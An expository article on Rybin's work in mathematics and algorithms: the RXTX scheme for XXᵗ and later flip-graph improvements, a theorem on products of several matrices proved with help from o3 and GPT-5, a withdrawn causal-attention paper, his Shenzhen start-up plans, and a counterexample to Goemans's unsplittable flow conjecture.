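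As an extreme example with single numbers, let the third row be (1, 1, 1, 1), let X₆ be 10⁸, and let X₇, X₁₃ and X₁₄ be zero. The correct entry is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which the ordinary method gives. In RXTX, m₆ = (10⁸ + 1)(10⁸ − 1) = 10¹⁶ − 1. The usual number format keeps about 16 digits and rounds this to 10¹⁶, so the result is 3 even if every other step is exact.

Strassen's scheme has the same weakness, and people use it where the entries are of similar size. In Shitov's example, a single run on one matrix, the largest difference in any block was 0.002 for both RXTX and the older recursion. Such errors may be harmless in training neural networks, where the computations are approximate anyway, but a statistician whose variables have very different scales would have reason to be careful.

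### The constant after RXTX

RXTX allows a further saving because two of its products, m₂₂ and m₂₆, each contribute to only one diagonal block (the second and third, respectively). These blocks are symmetric, so only half of each product is needed. Each multiplies two different matrices, but RXTX can compute half of such a product too, because its cancellations never require the left and right factors to come from the same matrix. Counting both as recursive calls gives 10 recursive calls and 24 general products, with a limiting share of 24/39, or 8/13 ≈ 0.615. *Exact Causal Attention with 10% Fewer Operations* (Rybin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported the same numbers that October for half of a general product.

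Khoruzhii and colleagues went further in November 2025 with a flip graph search, which involved no machine learning. This kind of search starts from a correct algorithm, usually an inefficient one, and makes only changes that keep it correct, whereas AlphaTensor and the loop behind RXTX have to find a correct algorithm among many incorrect ones.

The basic change is called a flip. Suppose an algorithm computes ab for one entry of the result and ac for another. A flip replaces ab with a(b + c) and recovers the first entry by subtracting ac, which the algorithm already computes. This gives a slightly different algorithm with the same number of products. After many random flips, two products may have identical factors, and the search then merges them into one. If the search makes no progress for 50,000 steps, it splits a product in two, which temporarily adds a product but makes new flips possible.

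Khoruzhii and colleagues ran these walks for up to a million steps each and collected 10,000 algorithms at each number of multiplications before trying for the next lower number. They used arithmetic modulo 2 or 3, which lets a computer pack many coefficients into one machine word and make about five million flips per second on each thread. They then converted the results to ordinary numbers where possible, but the conversion fails for some algorithms, including the one with 47 multiplications.

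For XXᵗ with 4×4 blocks they again found 34 products, but 12 of them are recursive calls and only 22 are general. Their general formula for a scheme with r products, q of them recursive, on k×k blocks is

c = (r − q) / (k^ω − q),

where ω is the exponent of the method for general products. With Strassen's exponent, 4^ω is 49, so c = 22/37, or about 0.595. This is 6% below RXTX and 11% below the older recursion.

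| Scheme | Recursive calls | General products | Multiplications at n = 16 | Limit with Strassen's scheme | Limit with ordinary multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older recursion | 4 | 2 | 1,686 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| RXTX | 8 | 26 | 1,546 | 0.634 | 0.464 |
| RXTX with two more half products | 10 | 24 | 1,516 | 0.615 | 0.444 |
| Khoruzhii and colleagues | 12 | 22 | 1,486 | 0.595 | 0.423 |

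The search for this scheme took ten minutes on a 48-core machine. With modest equipment, random steps reached a better result than RXTX, which weakens the case that reinforcement learning was essential to it. But Khoruzhii and colleagues built on an idea they credit to RXTX. They noticed that RXTX handles two corners of the result entirely by recursive calls, so they removed those corners from the problem and searched only for the rest. They also thank Rybin for his comments and suggest using reinforcement learning to guide future flip graph searches.

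They also beat RXTX using 3×3 blocks instead of 4×4 ones. This scheme uses 17 products instead of the ordinary 18, and its constant is 0.623 because nine of those products are recursive calls. Counting all products equally hides this advantage, which may be why nobody had found the scheme earlier.

The new 4×4 scheme uses 141 additions, about as many as RXTX used before that number was cut to 100. Khoruzhii and colleagues left numerical stability and fast implementation to later work, so there is no timing test to compare with Rybin's.

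No lower constant for real matrices seems to have appeared since. A different method, in *The 2M Multiplication Algorithm for Complex Matrices* (2026), splits A into a left half A₁ and a right half A₂ and forms the complex matrix Z = A₁ + iA₂. The real part of Z times its conjugate transpose equals AAᵗ. This lets a program use fast general routines and still keep the factor of two saved by symmetry, but it does not reduce the number of multiplications below 22/37 of Strassen's.

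The constants in the table also depend on Strassen's exponent. With the exponent of 9/4 from October 2026, the same formula gives 1.78 for RXTX, so for matrices large enough to benefit from that method, ignoring the symmetry would take fewer operations.

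## A theorem on matrix products proved with o3 and GPT-5, September 2025

On 18 September 2025, Rybin published a blog post about products of many matrices. In it he states that no algorithm in a certain class uses fewer multiplications than multiplying the matrices one after another. RXTX, by contrast, lowers the number of multiplications in a product of two matrices. He writes that he found the result in a few days, and only with the help of OpenAI's language models o3 and GPT-5. Among his results before July 2026, this is the clearest case of language models doing part of the mathematics.

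By January 2026 he had apparently not turned it into a paper, since Rybin listed it on his homepage under "blogs".

### Mixing two orders of multiplication

Let C(n, n) be the rank of the product of two n×n matrices, meaning the smallest number of multiplications needed to compute it. Let C(n, n, n) be the rank of the product of three, and so on. C(2, 2) is 7, and Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) credits Shmuel Winograd with proving that 6 multiplications are not enough.

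For three 2×2 matrices A, B and C, one can compute AB and then multiply the result by C, which takes 7 + 7 = 14 multiplications. Computing BC first and then multiplying A by it also takes 14. Rybin noticed that there are a great many algorithms in between, because an algorithm can follow one order for some terms and the other order for the rest. For example, the top left entry of ABC equals

a₁(b₁c₁ + b₂c₃) + (a₂b₃)c₁ + (a₂b₄)c₃.

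The first term follows the order A(BC), and the other two follow (AB)C. This mixture saves nothing, but a cleverer one might. Strassen's scheme shows that the obvious method is not always the best.

For k matrices, the sequential method takes (k − 1)C(n, n) multiplications. Rybin asked whether any algorithm can do better.

### The algorithms that the theorem covers

Rybin restricts the question to algorithms with three properties:

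- They add, subtract and multiply, but never divide.
- They are non-commutative, meaning that they treat ab and ba as different.
- Every intermediate expression is homogeneous in each matrix. All its terms contain the same number of entries from A, the same number from B, and so on.

Homogeneity excludes a₁b₂ + a₃, because only the first term contains an entry of B. It also excludes a₁b₁ + b₂c₂. As in the definition of rank, additions and multiplications by fixed numbers are not counted.

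An algorithm must be non-commutative to work on blocks, and therefore on matrices of any size. Raz (2026), in *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Arithmetic Circuits over Non-Commutative Rings*, also cites matrices as a reason to study such algorithms. Rybin thinks the fastest algorithms probably avoid division and are homogeneous anyway, but he admits that nobody knows for sure.

### Why three 2×2 matrices need 14 multiplications

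Every term of ABC is a product abc, with one entry from each matrix in that order. Without division or reordering, an algorithm can never remove a factor from a term or slip a new one into the middle. A term with two entries of A is therefore useless, as is one with b before a, or one with a directly next to c. Dropping all such terms leaves four kinds of multiplication:

| Left factor | Right factor | Where they join | If C is the identity | If A is the identity |
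| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| entries of A | entries of B | between A and B | remains | becomes free |
| entries of A | terms bc | between A and B | remains | becomes free |
| entries of B | entries of C | between B and C | becomes free | remains |
| terms ab | entries of C | between B and C | becomes free | remains |

The last two columns show the idea of the proof. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so c₁ = c₄ = 1 and c₂ = c₃ = 0. The algorithm then computes AB. A product such as (b₁ + b₂)(c₁ − c₃) becomes b₁ + b₂, which requires no multiplication. But a₂(b₃c₁ + b₄c₃) becomes a₂b₃, which still multiplies an entry of A by an entry of B.

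Only the multiplications in the first two rows remain, and they are enough to compute AB. There must be at least 7 of them, because C(2, 2) = 7. Setting A to the identity instead shows, in the same way, that the last two rows contain at least 7 multiplications. No multiplication appears in both groups, so the algorithm uses at least 14.

### The proof for any number of matrices

The general theorem is that

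C(n, …, n) = (k − 1)C(n, n)

for k matrices of size n×n, within the same class of algorithms. Number the matrices A₁ to Aₖ. The useful terms now contain one entry from each matrix in an unbroken run, such as A₂A₃A₄. Every useful multiplication joins a run that ends with some matrix Aᵣ to a run that begins with the next one, Aᵣ₊₁. Call the place where they meet cut r. There are k − 1 cuts, and the rest of the argument deals with them one at a time:

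1. Choose a cut r and set every matrix except Aᵣ and Aᵣ₊₁ to the identity. The algorithm then computes the product AᵣAᵣ₊₁.
2. A multiplication at an earlier cut has a left factor that ends before Aᵣ, so this factor has become a number. At a later cut, the right factor begins after Aᵣ₊₁ and has become a number too. All these multiplications are now free.
3. A multiplication at cut r has become a sum of entries of Aᵣ times a sum of entries of Aᵣ₊₁. The algorithm obtains every entry of AᵣAᵣ₊₁ by adding multiples of such products, so it must contain at least C(n, n) of them.
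4. Each multiplication belongs to exactly one cut. Adding up the k − 1 cuts therefore gives at least (k − 1)C(n, n) multiplications.

The sequential method uses exactly this many, so it is optimal. Ten 2×2 matrices, for example, need 9 × 7 = 63 multiplications.

The theorem treats the k matrices as unrelated. Powers of a single matrix take less computation, since one can compute A⁴ as the square of A² with two matrix products instead of three.

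The proof is short because it only compares one unknown number with another and never has to determine C(n, n). Lower bounds on C(n, n) are far harder to prove. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reacts to OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. He writes that he had never expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, perhaps the most famous open problem in computer science. Together with that exponent, Rybin's theorem means that algorithms in his class need roughly (k − 1)n^2.25 multiplications for large n.

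### The prompts to o3 and GPT-5

Rybin published one prompt for each model and linked to the replies. His account of who contributed what is based on these prompts and replies and on his own description.

When he asked o3 directly for the minimum in the case of three 2×2 matrices, it gave no meaningful proof, and its answer was wrong about which algorithms he allowed. He got the useful reply while discussing the class of algorithms with it. In his published prompt, he defines D = ABC and describes the permitted multiplications in terms of tensors. A permitted product is either a sum of terms ab times a sum of entries of C, or a sum of entries of A times a sum of terms bc. He asks whether six such products are enough to give every entry of D as a linear combination of them.

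This question is narrower than the theorem because it counts only the multiplications in the last stage, not those used to compute the sums of terms ab and bc. The answer is no. If the middle matrix B is the identity, each of the six products is a sum of entries of A times a sum of entries of C, and together they would compute AC, which takes at least 7 multiplications. This shows only that the last stage needs at least 7 multiplications, not how many the two stages need together.

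According to Rybin's summary, o3 suggested looking at the whole computation, setting C to the identity and counting how much each multiplication contributes to the rank of AB. Rybin did not mention the identity matrix or any other special choice of matrices in his prompt, so the central idea of the proof seems to have come from o3.

In a four-sentence prompt, Rybin asked GPT-5-Thinking to prove that M_k(n) = (k − 1)M₂(n). The prompt introduces k matrices of size n×n, defines M_k(n) as the minimal number of multiplications, and restricts the algorithms to "homogeneous non-commutative algorithms without division". OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), six weeks before the post.

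He therefore told GPT-5 the answer, which was a natural guess after the case of three matrices. The prompt contains no hint about the method. If GPT-5 saw nothing else, it rediscovered the substitution of identity matrices and also worked out how to organise the multiplications by cuts.

Rybin asked the question, chose conditions under which it had a provable answer, reduced it to the smallest unsolved case and recognised a good idea in a conversation that had started badly. This took judgement, but the models supplied most of the proof. In July 2026 he asked for a search instead of a proof, and Life.ru reported that he had to tell GPT-5.6 Pro several times not to stop.

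### Earlier work on products of several matrices

Rybin overstated the case when he wrote that there was no literature even on multiplying three matrices, although the earlier papers he overlooked measure something different. *Tensor surgery and tensor rank* (Christandl and Zuiddam, 2016) and *Nondeterministic quantum communication complexity* (2016) both study the tensors of "iterated matrix multiplication", which the second paper describes as computing the trace of a product of k matrices. *Inner Rank and Lower Bounds for Matrix Multiplication* (2017) also defines a version for the entries of the product instead of its trace.

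These papers count how many terms are needed if every term is a product of one factor from each matrix. For four 2×2 matrices, the ordinary formula has 32 terms, eight for each of the four entries. Christandl and Zuiddam show that 31 are enough and give a lower bound of 25. Each term takes three multiplications, so computing the 31 terms separately would take 93. The sequential method needs only 21 because it computes AB once and uses it many times. Tensor rank in this sense doesn't account for such reuse, so these results don't answer Rybin's question.

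A closer precedent for the method of proof is *New Lower Bounds against Homogeneous Non-Commutative Circuits* (2023), in which Chatterjee and Hrubeš choose a window of neighbouring positions in each term and set the variables outside it to one. If the window has length two, a multiplication can create only one new pair of neighbours, at the place where its two factors meet. For instance, the product formed by writing xᵢxⱼ for all i and j from 1 to n one after another contains all n² possible pairs of neighbours, so computing it takes at least n² multiplications.

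Setting the other matrices to the identity works in much the same way. Chatterjee and Hrubeš do not apply their method to Rybin's problem, and the proof of his theorem needs rank, whereas they count independent expressions. Still, o3 and GPT-5 may have adapted a published technique instead of inventing one.

### What homogeneity excludes

Chatterjee and Hrubeš call an expression homogeneous if all its terms have the same total number of factors. Rybin's condition is stricter. With a fourth matrix D, the multiplication (a₁ + c₁)(b₁ + d₁) satisfies the usual definition, but his class excludes it because a₁ + c₁ mixes entries of two matrices. The proof depends on the stricter condition, since this multiplication produces both a₁b₁ and c₁d₁ and would count at two cuts. The prompt for GPT-5 nevertheless uses only the word "homogeneous" for the condition.

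Such mixtures could conceivably require fewer multiplications. One way to compute ABCD is to find AB and CD and then multiply them. If an algorithm could find AB and CD together with fewer than 2C(n, n) multiplications, ABCD would take fewer than 3C(n, n).

Strassen conjectured that solving two unrelated problems of this type together never takes fewer multiplications than solving them separately. Yaroslav Shitov disproved the general conjecture in *A counterexample to Strassen's direct sum conjecture* (2017). His proof shows that counterexamples exist among very large tensors, but it does not construct one or show that any pair of ordinary matrix products is one. Rupniewski proved in *Tensor rank of the direct sum of two copies of 2×2 matrix* (2022) that two 2×2 products need 14 multiplications, the same number as when computed separately, at least over the complex numbers.

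Rupniewski's proof does not extend to larger matrices. Proving Rybin's theorem for four matrices of every size without homogeneity would also require proving that computing two unrelated matrix products together never takes less work than computing them separately.

The homogeneity assumption is unnecessary for three 2×2 matrices. Let A = I + X, B = I + Y and C = I + Z, where I is the identity. The second-degree terms of ABC are then XY + XZ + YZ, which equals X(Y + Z) + YZ. A multiplication can add something new to these terms only through the linear parts of its two factors. So the algorithm needs at least as many multiplications as computing X(Y + Z) + YZ from products of two linear combinations of matrix entries. Because order matters, Y on the left and Y on the right behave like unrelated matrices. This makes the computation as hard as multiplying a 2×4 matrix by a 4×2 one, for which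 the known minimum is also 14. For larger matrices the same argument gives a lower bound, but it may be below 2C(n, n).

In other problems, requiring an algorithm to be homogeneous can increase the number of operations it needs. Chatterjee and Hrubeš consider the sum of all products of n/2 different variables from x₁, …, xₙ, with the variables in increasing order. A homogeneous algorithm needs on the order of n² multiplications to compute this sum, while a general one needs only about n operations, up to logarithmic factors. Rybin's expectation that the best algorithms are homogeneous is therefore false for some non-commutative problems, even under the weaker definition.

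Two papers from 2026 prove lower bounds for non-commutative algorithms without assuming homogeneity. For certain expressions with n variables and n factors per term, Raz shows the number of multiplications must grow at least as fast as n^1.5. Shastri and Willumsgaard (2026), in *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Noncommutative Circuits*, raise this bound to n². They credit Google's Gemini with helping to remove a restriction similar to homogeneity from an earlier proof. Gemini suggested splitting each factor into a constant and the rest, then discarding every term with too many non-constant parts.

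These bounds hold only up to a constant factor, so they cannot distinguish 14 multiplications from 13. Rybin's theorem gives an exact number, but for a smaller class of algorithms.

### Matrices whose entries commute

When the entries are ordinary numbers, an algorithm may also use ab = ba, and this can save multiplications even for two matrices. For example,

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

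The right side has three products instead of two, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so the algorithm can reuse both. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications, instead of the school method's 64. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) gives a scheme with 21 multiplications for 3×3 matrices. It does not work on blocks, so it can't be applied recursively and does not improve on Strassen's exponent.

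Rybin's proof fails for such algorithms even if they remain homogeneous in each matrix. With three matrices of numbers, an algorithm can multiply entries of A and C first, then multiply by entries of B. The multiplication (a₁c₁)b₁ still multiplies two entries when either A or C is the identity. It therefore counts towards both groups of 7, so adding the groups no longer gives a valid lower bound.

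Rybin left open whether a commutative algorithm could be faster than the sequential method, and wrote that it would be "very interesting" to know.

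## Causal attention and the move into business, from October 2025

Rybin's next algorithm was for attention, which language models compute so often that even a small saving could be worth money. Rybin and colleagues posted *Exact Causal Attention with 10% Fewer Operations* on 5 October 2025 and revised it on 9 October. Rybin withdrew it two days later. The identities in the paper are correct, but the evidence that they save any time is weak. Rybin lists AutoKernel.ai as one of his affiliations in the paper, which is the first sign of a business.

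### Half the scores are never needed

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Attention lets each token draw on information from others. For every token, the model computes three lists of d numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. For a sequence of L tokens, the matrix QKᵗ contains all L² scores, where the rows of Q are the queries and the rows of K are the keys.

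In causal attention, a token can use only itself and earlier tokens. *LeetDecoding* (2025) contrasts this with the two-way attention of BERT, an older language model, and gives ChatGPT as an example of causal attention. ChatGPT writes from left to right. In training, such a model predicts every next token of a text at once, so if a token could use later ones, the model would have access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

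Suppose there are three tokens with queries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and keys (1, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 1). The second token's scores are 0, 2 and 1, but causal attention leaves out the 1 because it belongs to the third token, which comes later. The model divides the other two scores by √d, here √2, raises e to each result and scales the two numbers to add up to 1. The weights are about 0.20 and 0.80, so the second token's output is 0.20 times the first value plus 0.80 times the second.

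With 8,192 tokens, the model needs about 33.6 million of the 67.1 million scores. Rybin and colleagues do not count the obvious saving from skipping the rest. They measure their 10% against a method that already computes only the necessary scores.

### RXTX with two matrices

RXTX works for causal attention almost unchanged, because its cancellations also hold for two different matrices and causal attention needs only the blocks of QKᵗ on and below the diagonal. For example, the RXTX product (X₉ − X₆)(X₉ + X₁₃ − X₁₄)ᵗ becomes (Q₉ + Q₁₃ − Q₁₄)(K₉ − K₆)ᵗ, with the factors in the opposite order.

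With Q and K each cut into 16 blocks, the second block on the diagonal should be Q₅K₅ᵗ + Q₆K₆ᵗ + Q₇K₇ᵗ + Q₈K₈ᵗ. The algorithm uses seven products for it:

- m₁ = (Q₈ + Q₁₁)(K₃ − K₂ − K₄ + K₈)ᵗ
- m₆ = (Q₆ + Q₇ − Q₁₁)(K₆ + K₁₁)ᵗ
- m₇ = (Q₆ + Q₇)K₁₁ᵗ
- m₁₀ = Q₁₁(K₂ − K₃ + K₄ + K₇ − K₈ + K₁₁)ᵗ
- m₁₁ = Q₅(K₅ + K₆ − K₇)ᵗ
- m₁₂ = Q₈(K₂ − K₃ + K₄)ᵗ
- h₉ = (Q₅ + Q₇ − Q₁₁)(K₇ − K₆)ᵗ

The block equals m₁ + m₆ − m₇ + m₁₀ + m₁₁ + m₁₂ + h₉. Expanding the brackets gives 34 terms, 30 of which cancel in pairs. The first six products are also used in other blocks, but h₉ occurs only in this diagonal block, so only half of it needs to be computed.

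The whole algorithm takes 24 full products and 10 half products, equivalent to 29 full ones. The direct method takes the equivalent of 32, so the saving is 9.4%. Each half product is itself a masked product, so the algorithm also works on those ten. Repeating this indefinitely raises the saving to 11.1%.

Rybin and colleagues write that they found the algorithm with reinforcement learning and combinatorial optimisation, the same methods they had used to find RXTX. But all seven products that RXTX uses for its third diagonal block recur in the new algorithm. The search had apparently already found the identities by May, and the new observation in October was that they do not depend on symmetry.

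The saving is smaller at the sizes used in language models. A model runs many parallel copies of attention, called heads, and in each head d is often only 64 or 128. With d = 128, the blocks are 32 numbers wide, so each entry of a block product takes 63 operations. Avoiding the equivalent of three products saves 189 operations per entry, but the longer sums add about 29. The net saving is about 8%, or about 6% with d = 64. Rybin and colleagues report savings of 5% to 8% for the open models gpt-oss, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5.

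### The other triangular products

The weights form a triangular matrix P, and multiplying P by the matrix of values V gives the output of attention. Here a factor is triangular instead of the result, but exchanging the roles of the first factor and the result turns the first algorithm into one for PV. The score blocks are numbered row by row, leaving out those above the diagonal. The product m₁ has the first factor Q₈ + Q₁₁ and contributes to score blocks 3, 4 and 5. Its counterpart for PV has the first factor P₃ + P₄ + P₅ and contributes to output blocks 8 and 11. The second factor is the same except that V replaces K. All 34 products change in this way, so there are again 24 full products and 10 half products.

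Training also requires a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model. It contains four more large matrix products, each with a triangular matrix as a factor or as the result, so the same saving applies to all six.

Rybin and colleagues also mention a use outside language models. Some engineering and physics problems have the form Ax = λBx, where A and B are known symmetric matrices and the task is to find the vectors x and numbers λ. If B is positive definite, it can be written as GGᵗ with G lower triangular. Substituting x = G⁻ᵗy turns the equation into G⁻¹AG⁻ᵗy = λy, an ordinary eigenvalue problem. Computing G⁻¹AG⁻ᵗ takes two matrix products, each with a triangular factor. The algorithm may be more useful here than in attention, since these matrices can be large in both dimensions.

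### One win in four tests

Rybin and colleagues timed both algorithms on an RTX 4090, an NVIDIA graphics card sold mainly for games. They used random matrices with L = 8,192 and 32-bit numbers, and averaged 400 runs. The baseline was the ordinary matrix multiplication in PyTorch, a widely used library for machine learning.

| Product | d | PyTorch | New algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masked QKᵗ | 4,096 | 14.2 ms | 18.7 ms |
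| Masked QKᵗ | 8,192 | 27.0 ms | 22.3 ms |
| PV | 4,096 | 10.5 ms | 12.1 ms |
| PV | 8,192 | 20.5 ms | 20.8 ms |

The new algorithm won once, by 17%. It lost twice, and the last result is a tie within the measurement error.

Even the speedup over PyTorch is weak evidence that the new identities help, because the baseline was wasteful. The PyTorch command computes all of QKᵗ and then sets the upper half to zero, which amounts to 64 block products. The test program for the new algorithm computed 34. A plain program that only skipped the masked blocks would need 40 and might also have beaten PyTorch, but Rybin and colleagues did not time one.

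The values of d are also far from those in a real attention head. This matters because the algorithm saves arithmetic by storing intermediate results and fetching them again. The arithmetic grows with d, while the extra memory traffic for QKᵗ depends only on L. By the paper's count, this traffic is about 13 reads and writes per needed score. At L = 8,192 that is about 1.8 gigabytes, which takes nearly 2 milliseconds on a card that moves roughly a terabyte per second. Scaling the PyTorch time for QKᵗ down to d = 128 gives only about 0.4 milliseconds for the whole computation. Some of the traffic can overlap with arithmetic, but at this size the arithmetic takes too little time to cover it.

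FlashAttention, the usual fast method, works through small tiles of Q, K and V in the fast memory on the chip and never writes the full matrix of scores to the main memory. The new algorithm can't do this because its intermediate blocks are L/4 by L/4, or about 17 megabytes each at L = 8,192. Rybin and colleagues say that their algorithm is slower than FlashAttention on modern NVIDIA cards, and leave open whether any method of Strassen's type could be arranged to avoid the problem.

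Competing implementations have since become faster. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports speeds 1.2 to 3.2 times those of an earlier PyTorch implementation on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards, when arithmetic is the bottleneck. A 10% cut in operations looks small compared with such gains from better programming.

The algorithm is also less accurate than the ordinary method. "Exact" in the title means that, unlike some faster methods, it does not approximate attention, but it still makes rounding errors. Rybin and colleagues compared these errors at L = 4,096 and d = 128. With 32-bit numbers, the algorithm's average error in the scores was 1.7 times that of the ordinary method. With the 16-bit formats common in AI, its average error was almost four times that of the ordinary method, and its largest single error was more than five times as large as the ordinary method's.

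### The withdrawal

The preprint server's page for the first version lists Rybin as the person who withdrew the paper, but gives no reason. The third and latest version, from 11 October, is only a notice of withdrawal, but the first two can still be read.

The first version has six authors, who call the method Fast Causal Attention. In the abstract, they promise "noticeable accelerations" over both PyTorch's default programs and ones compiled with Triton, a language for programming graphics cards. The second version has five authors, who call the method Exact Causal Attention. Their timings cover only PyTorch, and they warn that optimised Triton programs may be faster still.

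Expanding the brackets in the second version gives the correct result for all ten blocks of QKᵗ and all 16 blocks of PV, so an error in the algebra does not explain the withdrawal. (One formula for the backward pass has its factors in the wrong order, but this is a notational slip.) The speed claim is the obvious weak point and may be the reason. The change in the list of authors could instead point to a disagreement about something else, but both explanations are guesses.

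Anyone can check the operation count, so it can be cited, but the claim of faster attention should not be cited as a finding. Rybin seems to make a similar distinction. In January 2026, he still wrote on his homepage that he had saved 10% of the operations in causal attention, but he left the paper off his list.

### AutoKernel.ai and the $100 million start-up

Two of Rybin's co-authors, Ding Tian and Zhihang Lin, also list AutoKernel.ai as an affiliation. A kernel here is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics card or similar chip, so the name suggests a business that writes such programs automatically. That would fit their work with Rybin, since their paper's algorithm needed a much better kernel than the one they had.

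In the summer of 2026 Rybin told HSE University that he was building "a $100 million start-up" with Chinese friends to discover new algorithms with AI, and that he would keep developing it in Shenzhen. He did not name the company. It may well be AutoKernel.ai, since the people and subject overlap, but no source confirms this.

It is also unclear from the sources what the $100 million refers to. It could be a valuation, money already raised, or what Rybin hopes the company will be worth. In the same answer he predicted that Shenzhen would soon be more important than New York and that winners of the Fields Medal and the Nobel Prize would move there, which suggests he did not mean the figure precisely. Without a named investor or a funding announcement, the figure is not evidence of the company's size.

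Another Shenzhen company, Zhizi Xinyuan, is close enough to cause confusion. The Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data (SRIBD), also listed as an affiliation on the attention paper, incubated the start-up in 2025, according to the institute's *Breaking the CUDA Monopoly*. The institute describes the company's field as "mathematics + AI", and its product is KernelCAT. *SZ-developed AI tool adapts large model to Huawei chip in 38 minutes* (Wei, 2026) reports that KernelCAT got DeepSeek-OCR-2, a Chinese AI model, running on Huawei's Ascend chips without human help. The company's engineers say this would previously have taken weeks or months.

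The city, the institute, the year and the word "kernel" all fit, and AutoKernel.ai could be an earlier or English name for the same venture. But neither account mentions Rybin or AutoKernel.ai. The work also differs from what he described to HSE, since moving an existing model to a new chip does not require a new algorithm.

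## The conjecture and the counterexample of July 2026

In 1996 Jon Kleinberg introduced the problem of supplying several customers from one source without splitting any shipment. Swamy and colleagues note that even deciding whether this is possible within given link capacities is NP-hard. In 1999 Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Michel Goemans showed that the problem becomes easy if each link may carry a limited amount above its capacity.

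### The theorem and the conjecture in exact form

Let x(a) be the load that a fractional flow puts on link a, and let D be the largest demand. The 1999 theorem states that for every fractional flow there is an unsplittable flow whose loads y(a) satisfy

y(a) ≤ x(a) + D for every link a.

The proof also gives a fast algorithm for finding it. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the fee per unit on link a. Goemans's conjecture is that, whatever the fees, some unsplittable flow satisfies the inequality above and also

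Σ c(a) y(a) ≤ Σ c(a) x(a),

where the sums run over all links.

No allowance smaller than D works in general, even if costs are ignored. If one customer's demand D is split equally over k separate roads, each road carries D/k. Sending the whole shipment along one road then overloads it by D − D/k, which approaches D as k grows.

The conjecture is Goemans's alone, and the three-name label that Rybin used conflates it with the theorem. Ge and colleagues credit only Goemans, as do Swamy and colleagues. Some papers state the conjecture as a claim that a fast algorithm can find the low-cost unsplittable flow. Rybin's example refutes that version too, because his network has no such flow.

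In geometric terms, the conjecture holds for a fractional flow x exactly when x is an average of unsplittable flows within the allowance. The first section's argument about averages shows that being such an average is sufficient. Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen (2023) point out in *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs* that it is also necessary. If x is not such an average, a plane separates it from all the permitted unsplittable flows, and the plane's coefficients serve as fees that make x cheaper than all of them.

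Some of these fees may be negative, but on a network without loops they can all be made positive. One can assign each point a number that increases along every link, and add to each link's fee the difference between the numbers at its two ends. This raises the cost of all routes to the same customer by the same amount, so the comparison between flows does not change, and large enough differences make every fee positive. Loops can be ignored, since cancelling flow that runs in a circle never raises a load or a cost. One can therefore search for a counterexample by looking for a fractional flow that is not an average of permitted flows, and work out the fees afterwards.

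### What mathematicians had proved before 2026

The conjecture was known to hold for some special demands and networks. In 2002 Martin Skutella proved it for demands that can be ordered so that each is a whole multiple of the next, such as 12, 6, 6 and 2. This includes demands that are all equal. Twenty years later, Sarah Morell and Skutella showed that for such demands the unsplittable flow can also be chosen so that no link loses more than D.

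A 1990 method by Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos covers networks with only two stages, in which the source supplies depots and the depots supply customers. In 2025 Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode proved the conjecture for series-parallel networks, which are built from single links by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side.

Traub and colleagues studied planar networks, which can be drawn on paper without links crossing, and assumed that the networks contain no loops. They proved that, if costs are ignored, there is an unsplittable flow in which every link's load is at most D above or below its fractional load. They also proved that, if the cost must not rise, there is one in which every load stays within 2D of its fractional load.

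Their method divides the fractional flow into routes that never cross in the drawing and numbers them in the order they leave the source. It then picks one route for each customer so that the choices stay balanced along the numbering. Traub and colleagues show that the division must be done carefully by giving an example with n customers in which a bad set of routes leads to an overload of n/2 times the largest demand, whichever of its routes one picks.

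They took their theorems as a positive sign for the conjecture. But nobody had proved the cost version for general networks with any fixed multiple of D as the allowance. Swamy and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that even such a proof would be a breakthrough. An extended version of the planar paper appeared online in *Mathematical Programming* on 22 July 2026, the day of Rybin's post.

### The network

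Rybin's network has a source s, three junctions u, v and w, and three customers t₁, t₂ and t₃ with demands 15, 10 and 15. The largest demand is 15, so the limit for each link is its fractional load plus 15.

| Link | Fee per unit | Fractional load | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s → t₁ | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| s → t₂ | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| s → u | 0 | 24 | 39 |
| u → v | 0 | 14 | 29 |
| u → t₃ | 2 | 10 | 25 |
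| v → t₁ | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| v → w | 0 | 9 | 24 |
| w → t₂ | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| w → t₃ | 0 | 5 | 20 |

Exactly two routes lead to each customer, one free and one paid. The paid route costs 30 for the whole shipment in all three cases.

| Customer | Demand | Free route | Paid route | Sent free | Sent paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t₁ | 15 | s → u → v → t₁ | s → t₁ (15 × 2 = 30) | 5 | 10 |
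| t₂ | 10 | s → u → v → w → t₂ | s → t₂ (10 × 3 = 30) | 4 | 6 |
| t₃ | 15 | s → u → v → w → t₃ | s → u → t₃ (15 × 2 = 30) | 5 | 10 |

The last two columns give the fractional flow. Its cost is 10 × 2 + 6 × 3 + 10 × 2 = 58.

### Why only one whole shipment can travel free

The three free routes share the links s → u, u → v and v → w, and every pair of whole shipments is too much for one of them:

- If customers 1 and 2 are served free, s → u carries 15 + 10 + 15 = 40, and its limit is 39. The last 15 belong to customer 3, whose paid route also starts with this link.
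- If customers 1 and 3 are served free, u → v carries at least 15 + 15 = 30, and its limit is 29.
- If customers 2 and 3 are served free, v → w carries 10 + 15 = 25, and its limit is 24.

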